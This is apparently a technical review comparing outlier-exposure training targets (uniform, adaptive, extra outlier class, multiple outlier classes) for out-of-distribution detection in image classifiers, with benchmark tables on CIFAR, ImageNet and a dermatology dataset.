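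Almost four-fifths of that large gain comes from house numbers (SVHN), on which FPR95 falls from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points for AOE. On handwritten digits, textures and scenes, the gains are between 1.6 and 3.8 points. This doesn't fit the school-bus explanation well. If AOE helped by keeping the resemblance to known classes, we would expect the largest gains on test outliers that resemble those classes, but house numbers resemble none of the classes in CIFAR-100.

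The near-OOD average for CIFAR-100 combines two very different results. FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet is below 0.3% with both methods, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the harder set, FPR95 falls only from 61.3% to 59.9%.

The choice of network matters more than the choice between these two targets. Switching from ResNet-18 to a WideResNet lowers OE's far-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 18.5 points, to 36.3%. Using AOE instead of OE lowers it from 36.3% to 35.0% with the WideResNet and from 52.3% to 50.2% with a DenseNet.

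Other results are more favourable to AOE. When Wan and colleagues scored the CIFAR-100 networks by energy instead of MSP, the joint version still lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 50.6% to 41.1%, so the gain doesn't depend on one score. AOE also still outperformed OE with two other collections of training outliers. Adding AOE improved three related methods, including MixOE, which *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as training on weighted blends of ID images and outliers. On CIFAR-10, AOE lowered MixOE's far-OOD FPR95 from 33.8% to 26.1%.

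Tuning may account for some of the difference. Wan and colleagues tried five ways of setting the outlier weight for AOE and found that they performed similarly, with a gradually changing weight doing slightly better. The OE figures appear to come from OpenOOD's own runs, so OE probably didn't get as much tuning.

### Random labels and fixed temperatures

To test whether the resemblance to known classes is what helps, Wan and colleagues replaced AOE's targets with random labels and with predictions softened at a fixed temperature. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

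| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (OE) | 19.84 ± 0.95 | 13.13 ± 0.53 | 30.73 ± 0.11 | 54.82 ± 2.79 |
| Random hard labels | 20.54 ± 0.13 | 15.47 ± 0.91 | 30.99 ± 0.36 | 51.23 ± 2.16 |
| Random soft labels | 19.20 ± 1.09 | 14.04 ± 0.61 | 30.39 ± 0.19 | 50.19 ± 4.28 |
| Fixed T = 3.5 | 19.48 ± 0.84 | 14.01 ± 1.08 | 30.71 ± 0.51 | 51.57 ± 1.79 |
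| Fixed T = 4.5 | 18.70 ± 0.93 | 11.35 ± 1.24 | 31.92 ± 1.82 | 46.30 ± 9.58 |
| Fixed T = 5.5 | 19.37 ± 1.08 | 13.89 ± 0.65 | 32.42 ± 2.31 | 45.64 ± 12.77 |
| AOE, alternating | 18.37 ± 0.57 | 11.88 ± 0.15 | 30.56 ± 0.14 | 45.71 ± 2.88 |
| AOE, joint | 17.44 ± 0.05 | 10.62 ± 1.50 | 30.09 ± 0.21 | 46.12 ± 2.26 |

Wan and colleagues don't define "random hard labels". The natural reading is that each outlier gets one known class, picked at random. If every class is equally likely, the expected loss is

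(1/K)(−log p₁) + … + (1/K)(−log p_K) = −(1/K)(log p₁ + … + log p_K)

which is exactly the loss for a uniform target. For the bus, the loss would be 0.07 with the label "truck", 3.07 with "dog" and 4.07 with "cat". The average is 2.40, the same as with a uniform target. Random soft labels also have this expected loss, up to a constant, as long as they favour no class on average. Both are then OE with random noise added to each training step. If the training algorithm keeps each outlier's random label throughout, however, a large network might memorise some of the labels instead of becoming uncertain.

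Random labels for outliers add changing noise that a uniform target doesn't, and this noise could have an effect of its own. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) proposes using such labels to make classifiers less sensitive to labelling mistakes in the ID data, and attributes the benefit to the changing noise.

On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, random hard labels give an FPR95 3.6 points lower than OE's, even though the two have the same expected loss under that reading. Label noise, variation between runs or differences in the training recipe could explain this. AOE's lead on that test shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.1 when measured against random soft labels, and 4.1 points is about the standard deviation of the random-soft runs. On CIFAR-10, AOE's lead over both kinds of random label is clearer, at 1.8 to 4.9 points.

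On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, fixed temperatures of 4.5 and 5.5 match AOE's average but vary far more between runs. A fixed temperature of 3.5 is more than five points worse than AOE. The learned temperature settled between 1.5 and 2, but the experiment included no fixed values in that range, so it doesn't show whether the temperature needs to be learned or just set lower.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE depends on training outliers that partly resemble known classes. In their examples, a school bus gets a target that favours "truck". An apron gets a nearly even spread, so AOE is almost the same as OE for outliers like it.

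### Several outlier classes for skin diseases

AOE keeps the original outputs and changes the probabilities in the target. The alternative is to add outputs. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) gave each kind of training outlier its own class.

Roy and colleagues' classifier identifies 26 common skin conditions from up to six photographs per case. Another 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, too few to learn reliably. They treated these as outliers and divided them into 68 conditions for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing, with no overlap. The training data had 8,854 cases of common conditions and 1,111 of rare ones. This is a demanding near-OOD test because every image comes from the same clinics and shows a skin condition.

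The network has 94 outputs in one softmax, 26 for the common conditions and 68 for the rare ones in training. Its loss has a fine part and a coarse part:

loss = −log(probability of the exact condition) + λ × −log(total probability of the correct group)

The two groups are "common" and "rare". Suppose the network sees a rare training condition and assigns 10% probability to that condition, 60% to other rare conditions and 30% to common ones. The fine part of the loss is −log 0.10, or 2.30, and the coarse part is −log 0.70, or 0.36. The coarse part is low when the network recognises that the condition is rare, even if it picks the wrong one. This matters at test time because test outliers belong to none of the 68 rare classes. The detector adds up the probabilities of all 68 and flags the case if the total is high.

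The table compares this with other targets on the same pretrained network, averaged over five runs.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, scored by MSP | 72.1 ± 0.2 | 81.3 ± 1.0 |
| Uniform target (OE), scored by MSP | 72.9 ± 0.3 | 81.0 ± 0.7 |
| One extra class | 75.6 ± 0.9 | 72.3 ± 1.7 |
| 68 outlier classes, fine part only | 78.3 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.3 |
| 68 outlier classes, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 ± 1.0 | 65.9 ± 1.1 |
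| 68 outlier classes, λ = 1 | 71.3 ± 1.1 | 80.7 ± 2.2 |

OE hardly improves on a network that never saw an outlier. Replacing one extra class with 68 raises AUROC by 2.7 points but leaves FPR95 about the same. FPR95 falls only after adding a small coarse part to the fine part. Putting too much weight on the coarse part removes the whole benefit, and Roy and colleagues compare such weighting to training a classifier only to separate common from rare conditions. The full method also beat a single extra class by 2.0 to 2.3 points of AUROC with three other kinds of pretraining.

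All the outlier-trained networks were trained on the same images, so extra photographs can't explain the gain. But the 68-class network had dermatologists' diagnoses for the outliers, while the single-class network had only a single outlier label for them. The gain could come from this medical information, from having more outputs, or from both. A network with 68 classes and randomly assigned labels would have helped separate these explanations, but Roy and colleagues did not report one.

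They did vary the number of outlier classes. AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 classes to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with 68. But the number of outlier cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finer labels either.

### Labels that the network assigns itself

Most collections of outliers have no reliable labels, but Wei, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *EAT*, use several outlier classes without needing them. They study "long-tailed" data, in which some known classes have very few examples. In their CIFAR experiments, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. A classifier tends to be unsure about images from the rare classes, which makes them hard to tell from outliers.

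Their network has k extra classes, three for CIFAR-10 and 30 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each training outlier, the algorithm finds the extra class with the highest logit and uses it as a "virtual label". If the three extra logits are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the outlier is assigned to the second class, and training then raises that class's probability. Similar outliers may come to share a label, and an outlier's label can change as the network learns. At test time the detector adds up the probabilities of all k classes, as in the skin-disease study. However, the loss does not force the network to use all k classes. If the network put every outlier in the same class, the result would be an ordinary extra class.

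The table gives averages over six sets of test outliers for CIFAR and results on one set for ImageNet. FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

| Known classes (long-tailed) | AUROC, OE | AUROC, EAT | FPR95, OE | FPR95, EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.9% | 75.5% | 68.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 66.3% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 87.6% |

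For CIFAR-100, the gains are mainly on distant outliers. AUROC rises from 77.6% to 83.1% on house numbers, but only from 68.0% to 68.3% on Tiny ImageNet, and it falls from 62.2% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10.

Besides changing OE's labels, EAT pastes images of rare classes onto outlier backgrounds, averages three classifiers that share features, and fine-tunes them on ID data. Wei and colleagues tested each part's contribution using house numbers as the outliers. Without virtual labels, AUROC fell from 97.9% to 84.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 83.1% to 74.0% for CIFAR-100. They don't specify what replaced the virtual labels. Plain OE reaches 95.1% and 77.6% on the same tests, so the replacement was probably not a well-tuned uniform target, and the large drops are weak evidence of how virtual labels compare with OE.

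Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to the changing labels, which vary the direction of the gradient and may help the network escape poor solutions. With only one extra class, the label can never change, so if they are right, one class should do clearly worse than several. But in their test on long-tailed CIFAR-10, results were "not sensitive" to the number of extra classes between 1 and 50, although three did slightly better on most measures. Much of EAT's lead over OE therefore probably comes from its other components or from using an extra class at all.

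Dividing outliers into classes clearly helped in the skin-disease study, where the labels were real diagnoses. It made little difference in EAT, where the network generated the labels. This suggests that the information in the labels matters more than the number of outputs. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used very different images and neither compared real, random and self-assigned labels on the same outliers.

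## Does the extra class generalise when all else is equal?

Most comparisons of the extra class with the uniform target also changed the training recipe, the outliers or the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one network with uniform targets and another with an extra class, using the same recipe and outliers for both. They then scored the extra-class network in three ways, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the score.

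### Near and far outliers

Both networks were 40-layer Wide ResNets trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The training outliers were about 8.9 million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Each training step used 128 labelled images and 256 outliers, and the two groups had equal weight in the loss.

The near-OOD test was the other CIFAR collection. The remaining test sets were house numbers (SVHN), 300 classroom photographs, celebrity faces, two kinds of artificial noise and pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. The researchers left out the faces when testing CIFAR-100 classifiers, because "man" and "woman" are among the known classes.

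The table gives AUROC for the near-OOD test and for house numbers. The score s1 is one minus the extra class's probability, and s2 is the highest known-class probability. A third score, s3, matches OE's maximum softmax probability (MSP) in an ideal network, and its AUROC was within 0.1 points of s2's on both tests.

| Network and score | CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-10 classifier, house numbers | CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 classifier, house numbers |
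|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 89.6% | 93.5% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| OE, MSP | 90.0% | 98.5% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Extra class, s1 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 60.5% | 97.4% |
| Extra class, s2 | 90.5% | 98.9% | 74.9% | 90.5% |

On the near-OOD tests, the extra class's own probability (s1) scored lower than a network trained without outliers, by 10 points for the CIFAR-10 classifier and nearly 16 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. Chance does not explain the poor result. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, s1 averaged 78.0% (standard deviation 1.0), while OE averaged 90.1% (standard deviation 0.1).

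s1 was the best score on house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, the CIFAR-10 detector using s1 accepted 2.4% of the house numbers, compared with 9.6% for OE. For the CIFAR-100 detector, the figures were 11.6% and 47.4%.

The common complaint about the extra class is therefore partly right. At the same threshold, the CIFAR-10 detector that used s1 accepted fewer than 0.1% of new OpenImages photographs but 72% of CIFAR-100 images. However, the detector caught house numbers better than OE did, even though they look very different from most OpenImages photographs. The extra class's probability generalised well to these distant outliers but badly to unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes.

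The source of the images may matter as well as their content. On pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the CIFAR-10 detector using s1 also did worse than ordinary training (86.4% against 91.3%). Those pictures have varied subjects, but they come from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so the detector may have learned to assign images to the extra class partly by their source.

### The score has the larger effect

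Comparing the OE network with the extra-class network scored by s3 isolates the effect of the target. Scoring the extra-class network by s1 instead of s3 isolates the effect of the score. The table shows how each change affected AUROC, in percentage points.

| Classifier and test outliers | Uniform target → extra class, both scored by s3 | s3 → s1, same extra-class network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | +0.4 | −10.8 |
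| CIFAR-10, house numbers | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | −1.1 | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | +0.9 | +6.9 |

Changing the training target shifted AUROC by at most about one point, while changing the score shifted it by up to 14 points. The near-OOD failure therefore comes mainly from using the extra class's output as the score, rather than from training with that class.

Other detectors without an extra class had the same weakness. In theory, energy fine-tuning, a separate yes/no output and a stand-alone network that only separates ID images from outliers should all rank inputs the same way s1 does. The table gives their AUROC on the near-OOD tests.

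| Detector | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 89.6% | 76.1% |
| Extra class, s1 | 79.6% | 60.5% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 76.9% | 71.1% |
| Yes/no output on a shared network | 68.3% | 47.8% |
| Stand-alone yes/no network | 58.6% | 50.1% |

All four detectors trained on outliers did worse than ordinary training, and three of them have no extra class. The energy comparison is not perfectly matched, because Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for only ten epochs. But the shared yes/no network followed the same recipe as the extra-class network and did even worse.

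The softmax may explain why the extra class did better than the yes/no outputs. With z₁, …, z_K as the known-class logits and z_{K+1} as the extra logit, the odds that an input is unknown are

p_{K+1} / (1 − p_{K+1}) = exp(z_{K+1}) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Ranking inputs by s1 is therefore the same as ranking them by log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_{K+1}. If two images have the same extra logit, the one with weaker evidence for the known classes counts as less familiar. So an unfamiliar object can get a lower score even when nothing about it raises the extra logit. A separate yes/no output lacks this information because it doesn't use the class logits.

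### Why the best score depends on the outlier

A CIFAR-100 picture of a lion may look much more like the CIFAR-10 training data than like OpenImages photographs, which would put its s1 close to 1. Its s2 is lower if the network is unsure which class to give it, while most CIFAR-10 photographs clearly belong to one class.

House numbers pose the opposite problem, especially for the CIFAR-100 classifier, which mislabels almost a quarter of its test images and has low confidence on many more. To accept 95% of ID images with s2, the threshold must be low enough to include unclear ones, so many house numbers are accepted too. With s1, unclear ID images still score highly, so the threshold can be much higher.

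On near-OOD images, s2 recovers only to about the level of ordinary training, at 90.5% and 74.9%, and OE is also at about that level. With OpenImages as the training outliers, neither target taught the network much about unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes. Results from the network with a shared yes/no output show that the near-OOD performance came from the class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, these reached 90.1% alone and 89.7% when multiplied by the yes/no probability.

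Users have to choose between the scores based on the outliers they expect, because picking the one that does best on the test outliers would be tuning on the test data.

### The weight of the outlier loss

Bitterwolf and colleagues also varied the weight of the outlier loss from 0.1 to 2, using the s3 score for the extra class. The table compares the results at 0.1 and 2.

| Measure | OE, weight 0.1 | OE, weight 2 | Extra class, weight 0.1 | Extra class, weight 2 |
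|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC on CIFAR-100 images | 91.3% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 on house numbers | 70.3% | 37.0% | 67.4% | 35.3% |

A higher weight on the outlier loss slightly worsened near-OOD detection and greatly improved the detection of house numbers. Each change was almost the same size with either target. Chen and colleagues used different weights for the two targets when they compared ATOM with OE, and in a comparison like that it is easy to mistake an effect of the weight for an effect of the target.

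### Changing the training outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried replacing OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images and with house numbers. The table gives AUROC on the near-OOD tests for each set of training outliers.

| Classifier and detector | OpenImages | 80 Million Tiny Images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OE | 90.0% | 94.8% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra class, s1 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 85.4% |
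| CIFAR-10, extra class, s2 | 90.5% | 95.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100, OE | 76.0% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100, extra class, s1 | 60.5% | 79.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100, extra class, s2 | 74.9% | 79.3% | 74.8% |

With outliers from CIFAR's own source, the near-OOD gap disappeared. Ordinary training reached 87.8% and 75.3% here, so both targets now improved near-OOD detection. The large advantage of s1 on house numbers also disappeared for the CIFAR-100 classifier, which accepted 35.7% of them with s1 and 34.4% with OE. The researchers used the networks released with the OE paper instead of training their own, but kept the same architecture and schedule for the extra class.

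These tests also cover the outlier-mining methods NTOM and ATOM, which Chen and colleagues had not tested on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 images, the NTOM and ATOM detectors for CIFAR-100 reached AUROCs of 62.4% and 63.5%, compared with 79.2% for the simpler extra-class network, which drew its outliers from the same collection without mining. NTOM nevertheless had the lowest average FPR95 of all the CIFAR-100 detectors in this comparison. Its different architecture, a DenseNet, may explain some of the near-OOD gap, but the good averages that Chen and colleagues reported do not carry over to unfamiliar objects.

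Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with uniform targets on house numbers, and it failed to reject other photographs. The house-number experiment adds the missing extra-class version of that test. The next table gives AUROC for both targets when house numbers are the only training outliers. The average covers all the test sets except house numbers.

| Classifier and detector | Uniform noise | Smoothed noise | Average |
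|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OE | 91.3% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, extra class, s1 | 58.3% | 99.8% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, extra class, s2 | 91.1% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, OE | 73.5% | 97.0% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, extra class, s1 | 24.5% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100, extra class, s2 | 67.3% | 96.3% | 77.4% |

All these networks separated CIFAR images from new house numbers almost perfectly. On other outliers, s1 was erratic. With s1, the CIFAR-100 classifier ranked uniform noise as more familiar than images from its known classes about three times out of four, yet it detected smoothed noise better than OE did. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the extra class's probability depends more on the choice of training outliers. With s2, the extra class was again close to OE, slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on CIFAR-100.

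Surprisingly, s1 did better on the near-OOD tests after training on house numbers than after training on OpenImages. House numbers are so distinctive that the extra logit may hardly respond to anything else. By the formula for the odds, s1 would then mostly reflect the strength of the known logits, much as an energy score does. The yes/no output, which cannot benefit in this way, scored only 55.2% and 49.0% on the same tests.

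### What the averages hide

Across five combinations of known classes and training outliers, the average FPR95 was 19.5% for OE, 19.3% for the extra class scored by s1 and 19.6% for the same network scored by s2. The combinations were the two CIFAR sets with OpenImages, the two CIFAR sets with 80 Million Tiny Images, and a nine-class animal subset of ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the differences between methods are "relatively minor". That is fair as an overall ranking, but the averages are nearly equal because large differences between the methods cancel out.

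For the CIFAR-100 classifier trained with OpenImages, s1 has a lower average FPR95 than OE only because of one test set, house numbers. The average over all six test sets is 31.1% with s1 and 35.0% with OE, but without house numbers it is 35.0% with s1 and 32.6% with OE. Even with house numbers included, OE has the higher average AUROC, at 90.4% compared with 88.4%.

Three of those six test sets also do little to distinguish the methods, because both detectors rejected nearly all the classroom photographs and both kinds of noise. Averaging over all six sets gives each of these easy ones as much weight as the near-OOD test. The near-OOD result is a much better guide for a medical classifier whose unfamiliar inputs will mostly be diseases that resemble the known ones.

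In Shah's apple-leaf study, the extra class led OE by 17 points of AUROC on flowers. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no such gap with their animal classifier, which had the same training for both targets. They used the ImageNet classes outside their nine animal groups as training outliers, and their test sets included flowers and cars. AUROC on flowers was 96.6% for s1 and 96.7% for OE, and on cars both were above 99.8%. Shah's gap may therefore have come from the different starting points and losses in that study, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the known classes in the two studies are very different.

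### Outlier classes on unbalanced data

Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) made the other main comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, using long-tailed data with the same 100-to-1 imbalance as in the EAT experiments. Their baseline, outlier class learning (OCL), is the simplest form of the extra class. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, gives outliers the label K + 1 and scores inputs by s1. They compared OCL with OE using the same ResNet-18 architecture, the same outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and six training runs per method.

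FPR95 in the table is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. The averages cover six sets of test outliers.

| Known classes (long-tailed) | Test outliers | AUROC, OE | AUROC, OCL | FPR95, OE | FPR95, OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 82.0% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.9% | 95.1% | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 89.8% | 89.9% | 53.2% | 41.1% |
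| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.8% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 73.5% | 73.6% | 86.3% | 81.9% |

The extra class was one to two points behind on the near-OOD tests between the two CIFAR sets, a far smaller gap than with OpenImages. The two targets had almost identical average AUROC, but the extra class had a clearly lower average FPR95. The pattern was the same on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, where AUROC was 68.3% for OE and 68.7% for OCL, and FPR95 was 91.0% for OE and 77.5% for OCL.

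Rare classes explain much of the difference in FPR95. When Miao and colleagues tested only the rare CIFAR-10 classes against the outliers, FPR95 was 72.1% for OE and 52.7% for OCL. For the common classes, OE was slightly better, with 20.6% against OCL's 22.7%. They attribute OE's difficulty to its uniform target, which they consider a poor fit when class frequencies are so uneven.

The score is another possible explanation, because MSP penalises uncertainty about which rare class an image belongs to and s1 does not. Miao and colleagues changed the target and the score together, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Energy fine-tuning, which also ignores uncertainty about the class, uses no extra class and did better than both methods, with an average AUROC of 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on CIFAR-100.

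The full method, calibrated outlier class learning, adds two losses and a correction at test time. One loss draws images of rare classes together and away from outliers, and the other separates outliers from the common classes. The correction adjusts the logits, including the extra class's, for class frequency. Together, these additions raised average AUROC to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 78.3% on CIFAR-100, but the gains over OE no longer measure the effect of an extra class alone.

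### The same method on balanced data

Wan and colleagues included OCL in their 2026 tests on the OpenOOD benchmark, where the known classes are balanced and the training outliers for CIFAR come from TIN-597.

| Known classes | Test outliers | AUROC, OE | AUROC, OCL | FPR95, OE | FPR95, OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 1.0 | 22.6 ± 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 96.0 ± 0.1 | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 13.1 ± 0.5 | 14.4 ± 1.2 |
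| CIFAR-100 | near | 88.3 ± 0.1 | 88.9 ± 0.2 | 30.7 ± 0.1 | 30.5 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 81.4 ± 1.5 | 83.7 ± 1.3 | 54.8 ± 2.8 | 51.1 ± 3.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 84.2 ± 0.4 | 52.6 ± 0.5 | 51.6 ± 0.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 88.2 ± 0.2 | 89.8 ± 0.5 | 35.2 ± 0.6 | 34.3 ± 1.5 |

The two methods perform similarly on all six tests. OE has the lower FPR95 on the two CIFAR-10 tests and OCL has the lower FPR95 on the other four, but several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The comparison may not be perfectly matched, because the OE figures for CIFAR appear to come from OpenOOD's own runs.

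Wan and colleagues credit OCL to Miao and colleagues but describe it only as assigning outliers to an additional class. They don't say whether they used the plain version or the full method, or which score they computed. The name suggests the plain version, which Miao and colleagues scored by s1. The full method's two extra losses also have little purpose when no class is rare.

Wan and colleagues give OCL's near-OOD results only as averages over two test sets, so OCL could in principle have failed on the harder one, but the averages limit how badly it could have done. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, OCL's average AUROC on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is 88.9%. Its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet can't exceed 100%, so it must be at least 77.8% on CIFAR-10, where OE reached 76.7%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the same calculation puts OCL at 89.7% or more on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 90.5% for OE.

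If Wan and colleagues used s1, the extra class's probability can work well on near-OOD images even when the training outliers come from outside CIFAR's source collection. If they used the known-class probabilities, their results agree with what Bitterwolf and colleagues found for s2. Either way, the extra-class network's result was far from the 60.5% that s1 scored after training on OpenImages.

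## Whether training outliers can stand for unseen ones

Whichever target researchers choose, they train the network to separate its labelled images from one set of outliers. Whether it also recognises other unfamiliar inputs depends on which differences it learns to use and whether the new inputs differ from the known classes in the same ways.

Even an ideal detector can fail badly on outliers of a new kind. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a position paper from 2025, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues consider inputs that are single numbers. In-distribution (ID) inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio of the two densities is

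p(x|i) / p(x|o) = exp(2 − 2x)

This ratio grows without limit as x falls, so the best detector for these outliers scores lower numbers as more familiar. An input of −2 is unusual for ID data but still about 400 times as common there as among the training outliers. Suppose the detector later receives outliers centred on −2. The table gives the AUROC of an ideal detector for two choices of training outliers.

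| Training outliers | Test outliers centred on 2 | Test outliers centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 2 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Half centred on 2, half on −2 | 85.5% | 85.5% |

With outliers on both sides, the best detector ranks inputs by their distance from zero. It loses less than seven points on one kind of outlier and gains almost 78 on the other. This is the basic argument for using a large and varied collection of outliers.

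### Cues that mark the dataset

A varied collection can still fail if all its images share a trace that the ID images lack. Researchers shrink OpenImages photographs to match CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. Some resizing methods copy single pixels and leave jagged edges, while others average neighbouring pixels and leave smoother ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that using different methods for the ID images and the outliers ruins the training. The network can then learn to recognise the resizing method.

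The paper describes the result in words, without figures. A yes/no detector classified its training images with 100% accuracy, and training with either the uniform target or the extra class brought the outlier loss almost to zero. None of the three methods generalised to the test outliers.

The formula for p(i|x), the probability that an input is ID, shows why a better fit to the training data would not have helped. Suppose that every training outlier carries the trace and no ID image does. A new picture of a lion, resized in the same way as the ID images, does not exactly match either group. If both p(x|i) and p(x|o) are zero for this picture, p(i|x) is undefined and neither loss constrains the network's output. A network that relies on the trace alone will treat the lion as familiar because the picture lacks it.

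This failure would affect the two usual scores differently. A detector that uses s1, one minus the extra class's probability, would accept almost every input that lacks the trace. A uniform-target network scored by its maximum softmax probability (MSP) would still have an ordinary classifier's uncertainty about those inputs, so it might do no better than a network trained without outliers, but it need not do much worse.

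Developers can check for this cue by resizing held-out ID images with the same method they used for the outliers. If the detector starts to reject these images, it relies on the resizing.

Hendrycks and colleagues had the same problem when they made outliers by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. All the noisy images differed from the originals in the same simple way, so the classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about their content.

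### House numbers as the only outliers

A whole dataset can also be too easy to recognise. This happened when Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers (SVHN) as the only training outliers. In that experiment, s1 was erratic on artificial noise. The table compares the detectors' results on photographs with those of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

| Classifier and test outliers | Ordinary training, MSP | OE, MSP | Extra class, s1 | Yes/no output |
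|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classrooms | 91.6% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10, OpenImages | 83.2% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 79.4% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, classrooms | 76.9% | 75.9% | 67.5% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, OpenImages | 74.6% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 43.9% |

Outlier Exposure (OE) made almost no difference on photographs, except for faces. It raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's average from 85.2% to 88.4%, but half of that gain came from smoothed noise. The extra class scored by s1 did worse than ordinary training on four of these five tests. This is the pattern one would expect if the classifiers had learned a superficial cue, since OE would then mostly rely on ordinary uncertainty, while s1 could do worse than ordinary training.

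The yes/no output did worst, ranking classroom photographs as more familiar than CIFAR images about two times in three. It may have learned mainly to recognise house numbers, and classrooms may look even less like house numbers than CIFAR's animals and vehicles do.

Bitterwolf and colleagues say the results were inconsistent because the training task was easy, and they call the inconsistency a form of overfitting to one source of outliers. Collecting more house numbers would not solve this, because the networks already recognised new ones almost perfectly.

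### Variety and difficulty

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of variety with AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging changes, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall.

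Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of outliers and 9.5% of ID images, the latter being OE's average false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10. With 100 outliers and 500 ID images, it flags 95 outliers and about 48 ID images, so its precision is 67%. With 10,000 ID images instead of 500, it flags 950 of them, and precision drops to 9%. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

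CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for 30 classes and 85.3% for 50. Adding more classes after that barely helped. In the paper's main experiments, the average was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, though the test sets may not have been exactly the same.

Adding classes also added images, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but another result better separates the effects of variety and quantity. Using only 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images made a negligible difference to detection, so AUPR should have stayed close to 90%. The full CIFAR-100 training set, which also has 50,000 pictures from the same collection, gives only about 85%. Variety therefore seems to matter even when the number of images and their source are the same.

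The variety of outliers needed may also depend on the known classes. When a CIFAR-100 classifier was trained with CIFAR-10 as its outliers, ten kinds of outlier had to represent everything outside a hundred known classes, and the classifier hardly improved on ordinary training.

Very different outlier collections can work about equally well. For the film-review classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. The average AUROC was 90.1%, compared with 89.3% for Wikipedia.

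In one experiment, giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise and other inputs without realistic local detail. Lee and colleagues had hoped that training at the edge of the known classes would also lower confidence farther away, but the result suggests that a detector needs some easy outliers as well.

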